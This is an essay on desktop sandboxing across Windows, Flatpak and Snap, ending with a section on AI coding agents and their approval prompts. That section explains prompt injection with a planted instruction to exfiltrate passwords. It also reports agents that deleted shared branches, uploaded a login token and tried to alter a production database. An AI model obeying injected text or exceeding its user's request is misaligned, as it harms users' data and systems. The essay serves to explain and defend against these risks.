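Microsoft's first large concession was the Desktop Bridge, known during development as Project Centennial and released in 2016. It let developers wrap an existing Win32 program in a package and sell it in the store. The packaged program could use features such as Windows 10 notifications and automatic updates. Windows also kept some of the program's settings and data in a private location, which made the program easier to remove.

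The package declared a capability called runFullTrust, and the program ran unconfined, at medium integrity with the user's full authority. The store listing described this permission as using all system resources. A program from Microsoft's store could therefore have a list of declared permissions and still read every file its user could.

Packaged desktop programs still normally run with full trust. According to Microsoft's instructions, a new desktop project made from the recommended template starts with full trust, and the developer can put it in an AppContainer by changing its declared entry point and deleting the runFullTrust line. On Windows 10 version 2004 and later, the developer can instead set a trust level. The edit takes a few minutes, but the developer must then deal with any code that relied on the access the program has lost.

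### Windows 10 S

In May 2017 Microsoft announced Windows 10 S, an edition that ran only programs from its store. This was the closest Microsoft came to making a store compulsory on ordinary PCs, but by then the store accepted Desktop Bridge packages, so programs from it were not necessarily sandboxed. In June the security researcher Matthew Hickey broke into a Windows 10 S laptop for the news site ZDNet in about three hours. He used a malicious macro in Word, which came from Microsoft's store but ran outside AppContainer.

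Buyers could leave Windows 10 S by switching to Windows 10 Pro, which Microsoft offered free for a limited time and planned to charge $49 for afterwards. In 2018 Microsoft turned the edition into a setting called S mode and made leaving free for everyone, although users who left could not switch back.

In February 2018, the journalist Brad Sams reported Microsoft figures showing that 60% of users had stayed with Windows 10 S on computers from manufacturers other than Microsoft. Of those who left, 60% did so within a day of buying the computer. Of those who kept it for the first week, 83% stayed with it. Many people could evidently manage with the store's selection, or never tried to install anything else. Those who needed a missing program seem to have found out quickly and then removed the restriction altogether, since Windows 10 S had no way to make an exception for a single program.

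### The end of UWP as the main direction

In 2018, Thurrott's *UWP Failed … and Now Apple and Google are Copying It*, an article on a site that covers Microsoft, described UWP as a failure "by any measure". Microsoft was already expanding the store to include more desktop and web programs. The article attributed part of the problem to people's habit of downloading programs from the web on Windows, Mac and Chrome OS computers. It also argued that desktop stores had far fewer potential customers than phone stores.

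In May 2019 Microsoft said it wanted to close the division between UWP and Win32 and treat both as Windows apps. The announcement did not end the suspicion Sweeney had expressed. A commenter on Slashdot's *Microsoft Wants To Close the UWP, Win32 Divide With 'Windows Apps'* predicted that ordinary users would eventually be able to run only programs Microsoft had approved, and thought convenient updates did not justify that restriction.

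Microsoft then moved features exclusive to UWP into a toolkit for desktop programs, first named Project Reunion and later the Windows App SDK. In 2021 it stopped adding major features to UWP and opened its store to ordinary Win32 installers. On a Microsoft forum (2023), a customer complained that the store had lifted requirements meant to improve security, privacy and reliability. He linked to a community spreadsheet intended partly to shame vendors that had not modernized.

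Apple kept requiring programs in its store to be sandboxed and accepted that some would leave, while Microsoft dropped the requirement to get more programs into its store.

### How much of the failure was due to the sandbox

The Windows App SDK gave developers many of the new features without requiring a sandbox, so anyone who had objected only to AppContainer could now use them. Yet Thurrott writes that developers ignored the SDK just as they had ignored UWP, because most new work had moved to the web and phones. This makes it unlikely that the sandbox was the main reason UWP failed. The comparison is imperfect, since by 2021 many developers had also watched Microsoft abandon several earlier platforms and may have avoided the SDK for that reason.

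Microsoft has also come close to testing the sandbox on its own, because developers of packaged Win32 programs can adopt AppContainer without the touch design, the new interfaces or the store. But PowerShell Gallery's *MSIX.AppIsolation.ps1*, a script from an outside packaging tool, includes a warning against turning on isolation for most packages, because many older programs need broad access to files and the registry and would break. This is one toolmaker's advice, not a measurement. A count like the one Blochberger and colleagues made on the Mac would show how many developers had tried isolation.

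The evidence supports different explanations for different programs. A simple consumer program could have worked in AppContainer, but its developer had other good reasons to avoid UWP. A backup tool, a programming tool or anything that depends on a system service would have had trouble with AppContainer even if Microsoft had offered it on Windows 7 without tying it to a store.

Microsoft acknowledged the low adoption in March 2026, during an online event about managing programs in companies. Poulsen (2026) had invited questions in *Feedback wanted* for the engineers of Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers. In a thread hosted by Microsoft (2026), a customer wrote that the original store should have solved the problems of installing and updating programs. Someone answering for Microsoft agreed on a technical level, but said that software vendors "unfortunately did not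 embrace this paradigm" or the changes it required, and that "we did not force this".

The "paradigm" included packaging and the store as well as confinement, so the remark is not an admission that developers rejected the sandbox in particular. The claim about force is true of Windows as a whole, but less true of Windows RT, or of the store before 2016, where UWP and its predecessor were the only ordinary choice.

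The customer replied that Microsoft's own teams for Office, Visual Studio and Teams had not embraced the model either. Another participant said his organization had tried the UWP version of a Dell program that updates computers, but it did not meet their needs, so they kept using the traditional installer. A third doubted that incentives would help much. He wrote that businesses depended on decades of existing software and that moving it to Microsoft's latest standard was "not even up for discussion".

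### Win32 App Isolation

In June 2023 Microsoft released a preview of Win32 App Isolation, which puts an existing Win32 program in an AppContainer and adds ways to keep the program working. According to Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023), it is intended to become the default isolation standard on Windows PCs. Microsoft aimed to limit the damage from a compromised program, reduce developers' work and avoid leaving security decisions to users through "cryptic security prompts".

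The developer has to put the program in an MSIX package, Microsoft's current packaging format, and list its capabilities. To find out what to list, the developer can use the Application Capability Profiler:

1. The developer runs the packaged program in a learning mode with low privileges.
2. When the program attempts something its capabilities do not cover, Windows allows it and records the missing capability.
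3. The profiler turns the records into a list, which the developer copies into the package.
4. Windows enforces the list when the program runs normally.

Profiling removes much of the guesswork that Mac developers faced when the sandbox returned an error from deep inside old code. But a profile includes only what happened during the test. If nobody prints, imports a file or uses an obscure plug-in, the profile won't show what those features need. It also records what the program does, which may be more than its task requires, so a developer who accepts the whole list gets a working program that may still have more access than the principle of least privilege allows.

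As on the Mac, users give the program permission to open a file by choosing it in a dialog or dragging it into the program. Opening the file from a right-click menu also gives permission. A component called the Brokering File System then opens the file for the isolated program. Windows also gives the program private versions of some files and registry settings, so old code can change them without affecting the rest of the computer.

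Old programs also open files the user has not picked. If the developer declares a particular capability, Windows can ask the user whether to allow this; otherwise it refuses access without asking. Windows always asks about requests for the camera, microphone or location. In the earlier example of a photo editor, picking beach.raw would give the editor access to that picture, but Windows could still need to ask before the editor opened the settings file beside it.

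Microsoft was right to worry about prompts for files that users do not recognize. An old program may need a shared code library or a protected registry key, and few people could judge such a request. Microsoft warned in its announcement that a compromised program could exploit this confusion to get the access needed to escape the sandbox. Even so, Thurrott's *Win32 App Isolation Enters Public Preview* noted that isolated programs would probably have to prompt users occasionally.

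Microsoft's *Sandboxing Python with Win32 App Isolation* (2024) shows how quickly this can happen. Its example gives an unmodified copy of Python the capability to ask for files. Windows prompts for the current folder when Python starts, then for the script the user runs, a file the script tries to write, and another piece of code it tries to load. Windows remembers each answer, so the user sees one prompt per file or folder and can reset the answers in Settings. If the user refuses, the script cannot reach the file by calling Windows directly or starting another program.

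The demonstration is a difficult case because Python can run any code and has no fixed set of files. Microsoft added the prompts only for illustration and recommended leaving them out on a server, where nobody could answer them. The developer can put the needed files in the package or in folders the program may already use. Both work best when someone knows in advance which files the program will need.

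### Where Win32 App Isolation stood in 2026

Three years after the announcement, Win32 App Isolation had not become the default. Microsoft's *Packaging an isolated Win32 application with Visual Studio* still carried a preview warning in April 2026, and a packaging tool on PowerShell Gallery still listed the technology as a preview in August. The newest feature in Microsoft's release notes dates from November 2024 and makes it easier to isolate a program without repackaging all of its files. Earlier work focused on reducing prompts when people browse folders, drag files or open them from a menu.

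According to Microsoft, isolation requires Windows 11 version 24H2 or later, and most programs need little or no change to their code. On older versions of Windows, the same package runs as an ordinary Win32 program. This avoids the problem that kept UWP developers from selling to Windows 7 users, but it leaves the program unprotected on those older versions. A program that offers services to other programs or sets firewall rules must keep the runFullTrust capability in its package.

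*Win32 App Isolation* (Sanfilippo, 2023), an analysis for the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, pointed out that developers must choose to use the feature. Like Apple's sandbox outside the Mac App Store, it therefore does little about hostile programs. Sanfilippo also thought it added to a long and somewhat confusing list of Windows sandboxes. Another of these, Windows Sandbox, opens a temporary desktop in a virtual machine and deletes everything in it when the user closes it, so it suits trying out an untrusted program better than using a photo editor and storing pictures there for years.

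### The consent prompts planned in 2026

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a plan that would cover programs whose developers had not chosen a sandbox. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) said that programs were increasingly changing people's settings and installing other software without their knowledge. Windows would ask for consent, as phones do, when a program tried to use files, the camera or the microphone, or to install unexpected software. The plan also applied to AI agents.

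A second part, Windows Baseline Security Mode, would by default allow only properly signed programs, services and drivers to run. Unlike Windows 10 S, it would let users and administrators make exceptions for particular programs. Microsoft promised to introduce the changes in stages and to keep existing well-behaved programs working.

Several companies, including Adobe and Raycast, provided supportive statements for the announcement. Raycast makes a tool that works closely with many parts of Windows, the kind of program that had the most trouble with Apple's sandbox. Its support is encouraging, but Microsoft had not yet required any of these companies to change their programs.

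The first permission controls reached testers on 21 August in Microsoft's *Windows 11 Insider Experimental Preview Build 26340.9233* (2026). Users could allow or deny access to the camera, microphone and location separately for each desktop program. Previously, one setting for each of these had covered all traditional desktop programs. Windows would now also show a prompt the first time a program tried to use one of them. *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* (Huculak, 2026) reports that the controls also reached the Beta channel, a later stage of testing, on 30 October.

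These controls do not cover files, so a Win32 program in the test version can still read letter.txt without asking. Programs that already had access to the camera, microphone or location keep it, which avoids many prompts after the update but leaves old decisions in place. Windows also may not correctly identify the program requesting access. Some programs appear under an unexpected name because they use shared components, and others appear as "Unsigned". Microsoft advises people to grant access only to programs they recognize, but this advice may be hard to follow when the name is unfamiliar.

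The second part has changed more since February. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026), published on 17 November, describes a first version that checks eight protections, including secure startup and restrictions on drivers. Windows reports a single yes or no, which programs can use to decide whether the computer meets their security requirements. The eight protections do not require ordinary programs to be signed, or confine them. This version is still in testing, with general release planned for 2027.

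## Flatpak and Snap on the Linux desktop

On Linux, sandboxing arrived as part of a new way to distribute software. The volunteers and staff of a Linux distribution, such as Fedora or Ubuntu, traditionally collect thousands of programs from their developers and adapt each to the rest of the system. Two newer formats, Flatpak and Snap, bundle a program with the libraries it needs, so one package can run on many distributions. Flatpak grew out of the GNOME project, and most of its programs come from the Flathub store. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, controls Snap and its only store.

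Flatpak and Snap confine programs by default, but developers wrote most of these programs to run with the user's full permissions. The packager is often not the developer and cannot rewrite the program.

### How each system confines a program

Flatpak gives each program a private view of the file system. When the program starts, a tool called Bubblewrap builds this view with namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel, and attaches only selected folders to it, so the program cannot see any others. According to *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022), the program also sees only the processes in its own sandbox, and a filter blocks some risky requests to the kernel. Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions* adds that a program that declares no permissions has no network access, almost no access to devices, and only limited access to D-Bus, the message system through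 which Linux desktop programs communicate.

Snap relies mainly on checking each attempt to open a file. AppArmor, a security module in the kernel, has a list of rules for each Snap and blocks access to any path the rules don't cover. These rules can allow most of a folder while excluding particular files in it, whereas Flatpak attaches the whole folder. Some distributions don't use AppArmor (Fedora uses SELinux instead), and Dunlap and colleagues note that most of Snap's protections are unavailable on them. A package that is properly sandboxed on Ubuntu can therefore run with very little sandboxing on Fedora.

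Both systems also inherited X11, the old Linux window system, which lets any program watch what the user types into the others. Its replacement, Wayland, prevents this, and Flatpak can block a program's access to X11 when Wayland is running. Simon McVittie, a Debian developer who also works on Flatpak, suspected that many security experts had switched back to X11 because Wayland broke something they used. Some screen-sharing methods, for example, had worked only because X11 treated all programs as trusted (McVittie (2020), in *major changes if gnu/linux dominates the desktop and/or mobile market?*).

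### One letter, opened two ways

Suppose Anna, from the Windows example, keeps letter.txt in the Documents folder of a Linux computer. She has a Flatpak text editor whose declared permissions don't include access to her files.

1. Anna chooses Open, and the editor asks a portal, a service outside the sandbox, for a file.
2. The portal shows her a dialog that lists her files. The editor cannot see the list.
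3. Anna picks letter.txt, and the portal makes that one file appear inside the sandbox.
4. The editor reads the letter. It still cannot find anything else in Documents.

A second editor declares access to the home folder in its manifest, the file in which a packager lists permissions.

1. Before the editor starts, Flatpak reads the manifest and attaches Anna's home folder to the private view.
2. The editor shows its own Open dialog and lists the folder directly.
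3. Anna picks letter.txt, and the editor opens it by its path. It could have opened the letter, or nearly any other file in the folder, without asking her.

The Snap equivalent of the second case is the `home` permission, which Snap turns into AppArmor rules. When the editor tries to open letter.txt, AppArmor finds a rule that matches the path. Snaps can also use portals.

Anna might not notice any difference between the two editors. McVittie described the portal's boundary as quite strong and the boundary set by declared permissions as extremely leaky. A reader of the Linux news site LWN (2025) wished for an Open dialog that gave a program access only to the chosen file. Another reader replied that the file portal did exactly that.

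### Why write access to the home folder defeats the sandbox

A home folder contains documents and also settings files that other programs read. Some of these files hold commands that run automatically, for example when the user opens a terminal. A sandboxed program that can change such a file can escape without exploiting a bug in the sandbox, by adding a command that an unconfined program later runs with the user's full permissions.

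A broader Flatpak permission, called host, covers most of the computer's files, including the home folder, so it has the same weakness. Read-only access closes this route, but the program can still read private documents and may be able to send them over the network.

The designers of both systems have blocked some of the routes. Flatpak once let a program with home access change the file that stores the user's adjustments to its permissions. It now blocks access to that file, and to other Flatpaks' private data, unless the packager explicitly requests it. Snap's home permission excludes hidden files and folders at the top level of the home folder, where most of the automatic commands and the SSH keys are. This is an advantage of AppArmor's path rules, but Dunlap and colleagues point out that a Snap could still overwrite programs that the user keeps in an ordinary folder.

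### Packagers and the programs they cannot change

A program gets portal support most easily through its toolkit, the library that draws its windows and buttons. Two common toolkits, GTK 3 and Qt 5, switch to portals automatically inside a sandbox, so a program that uses their standard dialogs may need no new code. Developers do have to write new code if their program handles files in its own way or is built on a framework without portal support. When Dunlap and colleagues wrote, the developers of Electron, the framework behind Slack and many other programs, had been discussing a suitable file picker for five years.

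Packagers usually cannot solve this. Outsiders commonly package closed programs such as Zoom and Slack, and without access to the code they can change only the permissions. If a program expects to find files by their paths, the packager must either declare broad access or publish a version that does not work properly. McVittie thought retrofitting permissions onto programs designed for full user privileges was even harder than building a sandbox that respects the user's wishes.

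Even developers who control an application's code may need to give it broad access. One contributor to GNOME's own image viewer, Loupe, has documented many problems that force it to keep holes in its sandbox. The GNOME developer Michael Catanzaro explains in *Fedora Must (Carefully) Embrace Flathub* (2025) that all of these could be fixed, but only with a lot of work that nobody has done. He asks whether Flathub should require developers to break such a program to satisfy the sandbox. The Flathub community decided that it should not, and in practice lets programs have the permissions they need to work.

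Catanzaro thinks the loose sandbox rules were originally a good idea because they made programs easy to package, which made Flathub popular and Flatpak successful. McVittie had given the same reason in 2020, writing that a framework with perfect security and no working programs was not practically useful. The Flatpak community expected to tighten the rules over time until holes became rare, but Catanzaro wrote that after a decade this goal was "not within reach". He also accepted that a few programs, such as file managers and tools that measure disk use, could never work in a sandbox.

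Flathub reviews programs' permissions. Its *Flatpak builder lint* requires packagers to explain any change in a program's access, which moderators approve or reject on the store's website. It also describes exceptions to the store's automatic checks as temporary. Catanzaro doubts that the review achieves much, because so many published programs have permissions that make "a total mockery of the sandbox".

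Users also weaken sandboxes by granting broad permissions. In the Fedora forum thread *Flatpak office suites sensible filesystems permissions*, a user found that LibreOffice had broad file access, while OnlyOffice and WPS Office could reach only certain folders and could not open the user's Dropbox folder or files on the network. The user gave both programs host access, which was far more than the missing folders required, and then asked what permissions an office program ought to have. Snap restricts this workaround because, unlike Flatpak, it limits the permissions a user can grant.

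Store warnings have also caused friction. In *App has "Unsafe" rating on Flathub*, a developer complained that a "big red scary" label discouraged people from installing a program that would be useless without the home folder. He argued that the program could not touch the rest of the system, but that limit gives little protection, because the home folder contains the user's documents and the files that make an escape possible. His complaint was partly fair, though, because the label does not show whether a program has a good reason for its access.

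A commenter on Catanzaro's article, whose own program was rated "Potentially unsafe", proposed that human reviewers judge how reasonable each program's permissions are. Catanzaro preferred an automatic rating because reviewers would disagree about what is safe. He admitted that automatic ratings worked badly while developers could not drop permissions without breaking their programs. GNOME's web browser, for example, got a poor rating only because it could access the Downloads folder, which browsers normally need. He wanted Fedora to start by rewarding programs with good ratings, perhaps by listing them first, and to leave penalties for later.

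### flatkill.org and the replies

The best-known attack on Flatpak came from the anonymous website flatkill.org. Its second article, *Flatpak* (2020), repeated the charge that the sandbox was "a lie". It stated that almost all popular programs on Flathub had access to the user's home directory or the host file system, and named GIMP, Inkscape, Audacity, VLC and several programming tools. GNOME's software store nevertheless marked such programs with a reassuring blue "sandboxed" icon.

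The article also objected to bundled libraries. A traditional distribution can fix a security bug in a library by updating one shared copy, but a Flatpak may carry its own. The author reported taking about 20 minutes to find a program that had host access and bundled a library with a publicly known flaw. Everyday complaints included a tool for typing Chinese that had not worked properly in Flatpaks for two years.

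In February 2021, a Flathub packager who writes as TheEvilSkeleton checked flatkill.org's claim about popular programs by reading the manifests of the 50 that Flathub listed as most popular. Of these, 23 had home or host access, well short of "almost all", although some programs may have changed since flatkill.org's article. TheEvilSkeleton agreed that write access to start-up files was a problem and suggested that Flatpak block it.

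He also defended the packagers, arguing that a programming tool has to reach the user's projects and that moving GIMP or Inkscape entirely to portals was technically complicated. Programs with broad file access still could not see processes outside the sandbox or take screenshots through the desktop without permission. These restrictions hold for an ordinary program with a bug, but they give little protection once an attacker has used access to the home folder to escape the sandbox. He thought the criticism of the misleading icon had been justified, and noted that GNOME's store had since begun to warn about file access.

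TheEvilSkeleton's answer about libraries was weaker. The developer of the program in flatkill.org's example told him that the program never used the vulnerable part of the library, which made that case less serious. But TheEvilSkeleton had also argued that most distributions left the same library unpatched. He later corrected this and apologized, because several major distributions had fixed it.

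The general concern about old libraries is still valid. Catanzaro found in July 2025 that 994 of 3,438 Flathub programs relied on a runtime, a shared set of libraries, that no longer received updates. He insisted that a sandbox was an extra layer of defense and no excuse for leaving bugs unfixed.

TheEvilSkeleton's count suggests that flatkill.org exaggerated how common broad access was. But the 23 programs included GIMP, LibreOffice and VLC, which open pictures, documents and videos that may come from strangers. Catanzaro considers such programs especially risky. He knew of only one real attack on a GNOME user, which used a malicious video opened in the desktop's video player. One known case is little evidence that attacks are common, but it shows which kind of program benefits from a sandbox.

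### What 283 programs declared

Dunlap and colleagues at North Carolina State University made a more systematic comparison. In September 2020 they downloaded the details of all 919 programs on Flathub and all 2,264 in the Snap Store. Comparing the entire stores would have been misleading because Snap also carries server software and command-line tools, so they looked for programs available in both. They searched first by name, then by the command that starts each program, and finally by approximate matching and manual searches, and found 283 pairs.

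The study checked whether each program's permissions left an obvious way to run code outside the sandbox. It assumed the sandbox software itself was secure and examined only the permissions packagers had declared.

| | Flatpak | Snap |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious way out | 41.7% | 9.9% |
| Cause | Home access (14.1%) or host access (27.6%) | Classic confinement, which applies no sandbox |
| No obvious way out | 58.3% | 90.1% |

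Snap's better result is largely due to AppArmor. Most Snaps outside classic confinement also had access to the home folder, but the permission did not cover the hidden files that programs usually use to escape the sandbox. They could still read and change most of the user's documents. The 90.1% figure therefore measures how many programs stay inside their sandbox, not how many have narrow access to files.

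Packagers tried to limit access where the system let them. For communication with other programs in the user's session, 42% of the Flatpaks had specific permissions and only 2% had unrestricted access. File access was the exception, with 43% having broad permissions, 34% having narrower ones, and the rest declaring none. Dunlap and colleagues suggested that many programs could drop their file permissions if their developers adopted the file portal.

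They checked the same programs again in July 2021 and found that about 30% had changed their permissions. About 90% of the added permissions were specific. The packager of the messaging program Signal, for example, had replaced access to the whole home folder with access to particular folders. After Snap introduced a permission for playing sound, 40 Snaps switched to it from a broader one with known security problems. Packagers evidently used better options when they had them, which supports the view that missing features caused more of the broad access than carelessness did.

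### Too much access and too little

About three quarters of the matched programs declared different kinds of access in the two stores. Some differences were technical, but others meant that at least one packager had made a mistake. An expert tested the programs that differed on files or the network by trying their menus, reading their documentation and removing permissions that seemed unnecessary. The results were as follows:

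| | Too little access, Flatpak | Too little access, Snap | Too much access, Flatpak | Too much access, Snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 10 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Network | 9 | 0 | 5 | 37 |

Dunlap and colleagues describe giving programs too much access and giving them too little as almost equally common mistakes. Their counts support this for files, where 15 programs had too much access and 17 had too little, but not for the network, where 42 had too much and only 9 had too little. Fifteen of the 37 Snaps with unnecessary network access came from KDE, a Linux desktop project, and all 15 had the same permissions, probably because someone reused one list.

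Unnecessary access often did no visible harm. The Snap of Mr. Rescue, a firefighting game, had the home permission but worked perfectly without it, and even kept its high scores. Users would have had no reason to notice the extra permission or complain to the packager about it.

Users could easily notice when a sandbox gave a program too little access. The Flatpak version of NordPass, a password manager, had no access to the user's files. When users tried to import saved passwords, the file dialog showed only the inside of the sandbox, so they had to find its location on disk and move the passwords there by hand. The Snap version did not have this problem because it had access to the home folder. Dunlap and colleagues warned that frustrated users might give up on a program or get it from a less secure source. Switching to the Snap would have let users import their passwords, but it would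 also have given the password manager access to most of their home folder.

These counts are minimums, because the expert did not test programs whose two versions matched and so would have missed any mistake that both packagers made. The sample also covers only programs packaged for both stores, and these may differ from the programs people use most. In TheEvilSkeleton's count of 50 popular programs five months later, 46% had home or host access. This is close to the 41.7% in the matched sample, but 50 programs are too few for a precise comparison.

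Neither figure is a reliable guide to Flathub now. The store had 3,249 programs at the end of 2025, according to heise online's *Linux*, more than three times as many as when Dunlap and colleagues collected their data. Catanzaro, an experienced developer, judged in July 2025 that broad permissions undermined the sandbox "as often as not", but his judgment is not a count. Applying the old 41.7% to the larger store would give about 1,350 programs, but newer programs may use portals more often, and older ones may have changed. Flathub publishes its manifests, so repeating the count would be fairly easy.

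### Classic confinement for code editors

A Snap packager can request classic confinement, which runs a program without a sandbox and gives it the same freedom as traditional Linux software. Snap Store reviewers must approve each request manually. Most Snaps use strict confinement, which enforces the declared permissions.

Code editors often get classic confinement because their users expect them to open any file on the computer. *Permissions Prompting*, by Canonical engineer Oliver Calder, lists Visual Studio Code, Emacs, Neovim, Sublime Text and Kate as examples, along with compilers, which need similar access. An editor may have to change a project, a hidden settings file and a system file in the same session. No declared list of folders could cover every user's projects, and picking files one by one would be as impractical as it was for Sourcetree and BBEdit on the Mac.

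The Snap version of the text editor gedit, by contrast, uses strict confinement. One user told Calder that he had stopped using it because he could not edit his SSH settings or system files. He also thought it could open only the Documents folder, but Calder explained that it could reach most of the home folder except hidden files. Calder said the strict version was generally safer but acknowledged its limits for this kind of work.

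Flatpak has no single mode equivalent to Snap's classic confinement, but a packager can come close by declaring host access and permission to run commands outside the sandbox. Flathub's automatic checks only warn about the permission to run outside commands, although moderators still review it. Snap's approach is clearer because it records that a program has no sandbox, whereas a Flatpak with enough permissions is still technically sandboxed but can do almost anything the user can.

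### Ubuntu's optional prompts

Canonical has since added permission prompts that work even with old programs. The prompts first appeared in Ubuntu 24.10, where they covered only files in the home folder. Calder explains that they now also cover the camera and microphone, and that Ubuntu 26.04 is the first long-term support release to include them. Canonical still describes the feature as experimental, and users have to turn it on in the Security Center.

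When a video editor with the home permission tries to open a film, the following happens:

1. AppArmor finds a rule that would normally allow the access, but which now carries an instruction to ask. It holds the attempt and notifies the Snap service.
2. The service looks for an earlier answer that covers this file. If there is one, it applies that answer without asking again.
3. Otherwise a dialog asks the user whether to allow or deny the access, for how long, and for which files or folders.
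4. AppArmor carries out the decision, and the editor continues.

The developer does not have to change anything, which is the main advantage over portals. A user can let the video editor reach the Videos folder permanently while stopping a chat program from looking through Documents. As on the Mac, files the user picks in a system dialog should not trigger a prompt.

Calder called the system "a filter, rather than a hole punch". It can only refuse access that the program's permissions already allow, so it would not have helped the gedit user open his SSH settings. It works by changing the rules that confine a Snap, and a program in classic confinement has no such limits, so the prompts are unlikely to restrict the editors and compilers that have the most access.

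This lets packagers keep broad permissions without giving every program all of that access from the start. However, users must answer more questions, and the studies of repeated dialogs on other systems suggest that people may stop reading them. The LWN reader who had not heard of the file portal predicted that sandboxing old programs would create a maze of prompts that users turned off or learned to ignore. Canonical has reduced repeated prompts and lets an answer cover a whole folder. But while the feature is optional, the people who turn it on are probably more interested in permissions than most, so their reactions may not show how others would respond.

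Calder suggested setting rules in advance for servers, where there is often nobody to answer permission prompts. For example, a rule could let a video converter reach only the Videos folder. This would give an old program a narrow sandbox without prompts.

### Flatpak in 2026

Flatpak has become popular despite the disputes over its sandbox. Annual downloads from Flathub rose from 27.3 million in 2020 to 360.4 million in 2024, according to Linuxiac's *Flathub Sees Over 435 Million Downloads in 2025*. Flathub's *2025 Year in Review* reports 438.2 million for 2025, up 21.6%. Firefox, Chrome and Discord were the most downloaded programs. These figures do not show that people wanted confinement, because Flatpak also offers recent versions of programs that run on nearly any distribution, and on some versions of Fedora it is the only normal way to install a desktop program.

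The growth did not bring enough maintainers. In April 2025 Sebastian Wick, a Flatpak developer at Red Hat, told a Linux conference that the project was stagnant (Wick, *The Future of Flatpak*). Security work continued, but maintainers had left and proposed features waited for months or years. Newcomers got too little feedback to learn the code, which made the shortage worse. He argued that many problems people blamed on Flatpak came from missing portals, and nobody was working on the document portal. Programs such as Blender, Steam and music players needed a way to manage a whole library of files, perhaps spread over several disks.

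By November 2025 the situation had improved somewhat. Wick wrote in *Flatpak Happenings* (2025) that he had taken over maintenance, others had become more involved, and the backlog had shrunk considerably. The features they had finished included permissions that depend on the user's system.

Conditional permissions let packagers tighten a program's sandbox on up-to-date systems without breaking the program on older ones. For example, a program that uses a USB scanner might once have declared access to every device, including the webcam. A newer portal lets the user approve just the scanner, but removing the broad permission would break the program on systems without the portal. With a conditional permission, the packager can grant general USB access only on those systems.

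Flathub currently allows only three such conditions, all for USB or input devices such as game controllers, and none replaces access to the home folder. The method could help with future file portals, but somebody would first have to build a portal for whole libraries, and developers would have to use it. *Flatpak and Portals* (Wick, 2026), a talk given in May, still listed improvements to the document portal as work that needed volunteers.

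Wick also described what happened when the maintainers fixed a serious bug that Codean Labs, a security company, had found in an audit of Flatpak. The bug let any Flatpak program read and change files outside its sandbox and run code there. Unlike the escape through the home folder, it did not depend on the program's permissions. Solar Designer (2026), in *4 security fixes in Flatpak, including critical CVE-2026-34078*, reported in April that version 1.16.4 fixed the bug and that the next version repaired problems caused by the fix.

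According to Wick, the fix had broken Steam, GNOME's web browser and every program based on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome. Finding and repairing the faults took a week, and he concluded that the project needed more tests and should release such changes on a Monday. People who had installed the update promptly were safer but may have been unable to use their browser. The only other protection, turning off the affected portal, could also make programs misbehave.

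In August, Flatpak 1.18.1 fixed ten more flaws, including another that gave a program full access to the user's files (McVittie (2026), *Flatpak 1.18.1 fixes multiple vulnerabilities*). Wick had said in May that people were sending the project worthless AI-written security reports, but that language models were now finding real bugs too. Dunlap and colleagues' figure of 58.3% does not account for such flaws because they examined only permissions.

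Wick and another developer, Adrian Vovk, have begun planning a successor to Flatpak, but their *Flatpak Next* gives no timeline. Wick had warned the previous November that a rewrite alone would not make Flatpak much better, because it would still depend on new portals and on changes elsewhere in the Linux desktop.

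## AI coding agents: sandboxes, approval prompts and the options that remove them

People who package a Flatpak or a Snap can test the finished program to find out what access it needs. The makers of AI coding agents cannot do this, because an agent chooses its commands only after the user describes a task. They have relied on permission prompts, sandboxes and, since 2026, a second AI model that answers most of the prompts for the user. They also offer options that remove these limits, and many developers use those options.

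A coding agent is a language model connected to a program on the developer's computer. The program sends the developer's request to the model, which replies with an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can run in a terminal, while Cursor is a code editor with its own agent. Without further limits, the agent's commands run with all of the user's permissions, and on a Mac they inherit whatever access the user has given Terminal.

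### Installing a package and running the tests

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a library for handling dates to a JavaScript project and check that the tests still pass. The agent may need only two commands, `npm install` followed by the library's name, and `npm test`. Between them, these commands can need all of the following:

| Access | Where it is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | The folder the developer opened | Recording the new library, storing its files and running the tests |
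| Package registry | The internet | Downloading the library and any others it depends on |
| Cache | Usually the home folder, outside the project | Reusing files from earlier downloads |
| Credentials | A settings file in the home folder or the project | Logging in to a private registry or a test database |
| Temporary files and local services | Elsewhere on the computer | Starting a web server or database for the tests |

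Only the first item fits entirely inside the project. The commands also run other people's code, since many packages include scripts that run during installation, and the tests then run the library itself. Developers took this risk long before they had agents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that developers already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. But an agent may also choose the package, and attackers publish malicious packages under names similar to those of popular ones.

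### Prompt injection and overeager agents

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that an AI agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. The model receives the developer's request and the contents of files as text in one conversation, and it can't always tell which text carries the developer's authority. In the example, the agent might read the documentation before installing the library. If someone had planted a sentence there telling AI agents to send the project's passwords to a website, the agent might obey and still carry on with the task.

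Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to alter a production database. Anthropic calls such agents overeager because they were trying to help but went beyond what the user had asked for.

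A sandbox for an agent has to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent controlled by an attacker could send away SSH keys if it had unrestricted network access, and could escape its sandbox if it could change files without restriction. Installing a package requires some access to both.

### Default settings in December 2026

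The table compares the four agents at their default settings. Its sources are Anthropic's documentation and Cursor's *Run Modes*, both as of late November, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Google's *Core concepts*, which are several months older.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to files without asking | In the project, except sensitive settings files; elsewhere if a classifier agrees | In the project and temporary folders | None | In the project and temporary folders |
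| Network | Open to commands the classifier allows | Off for commands | Available to commands the user approves | For sandboxed commands, a list of permitted addresses |
| What triggers a prompt | The first read outside the project, deleting an important folder, or repeated blocks by the classifier | Changing files outside the project or using the network | Changing a file or running a shell command | The agent wants to go ahead after the classifier blocks an action |
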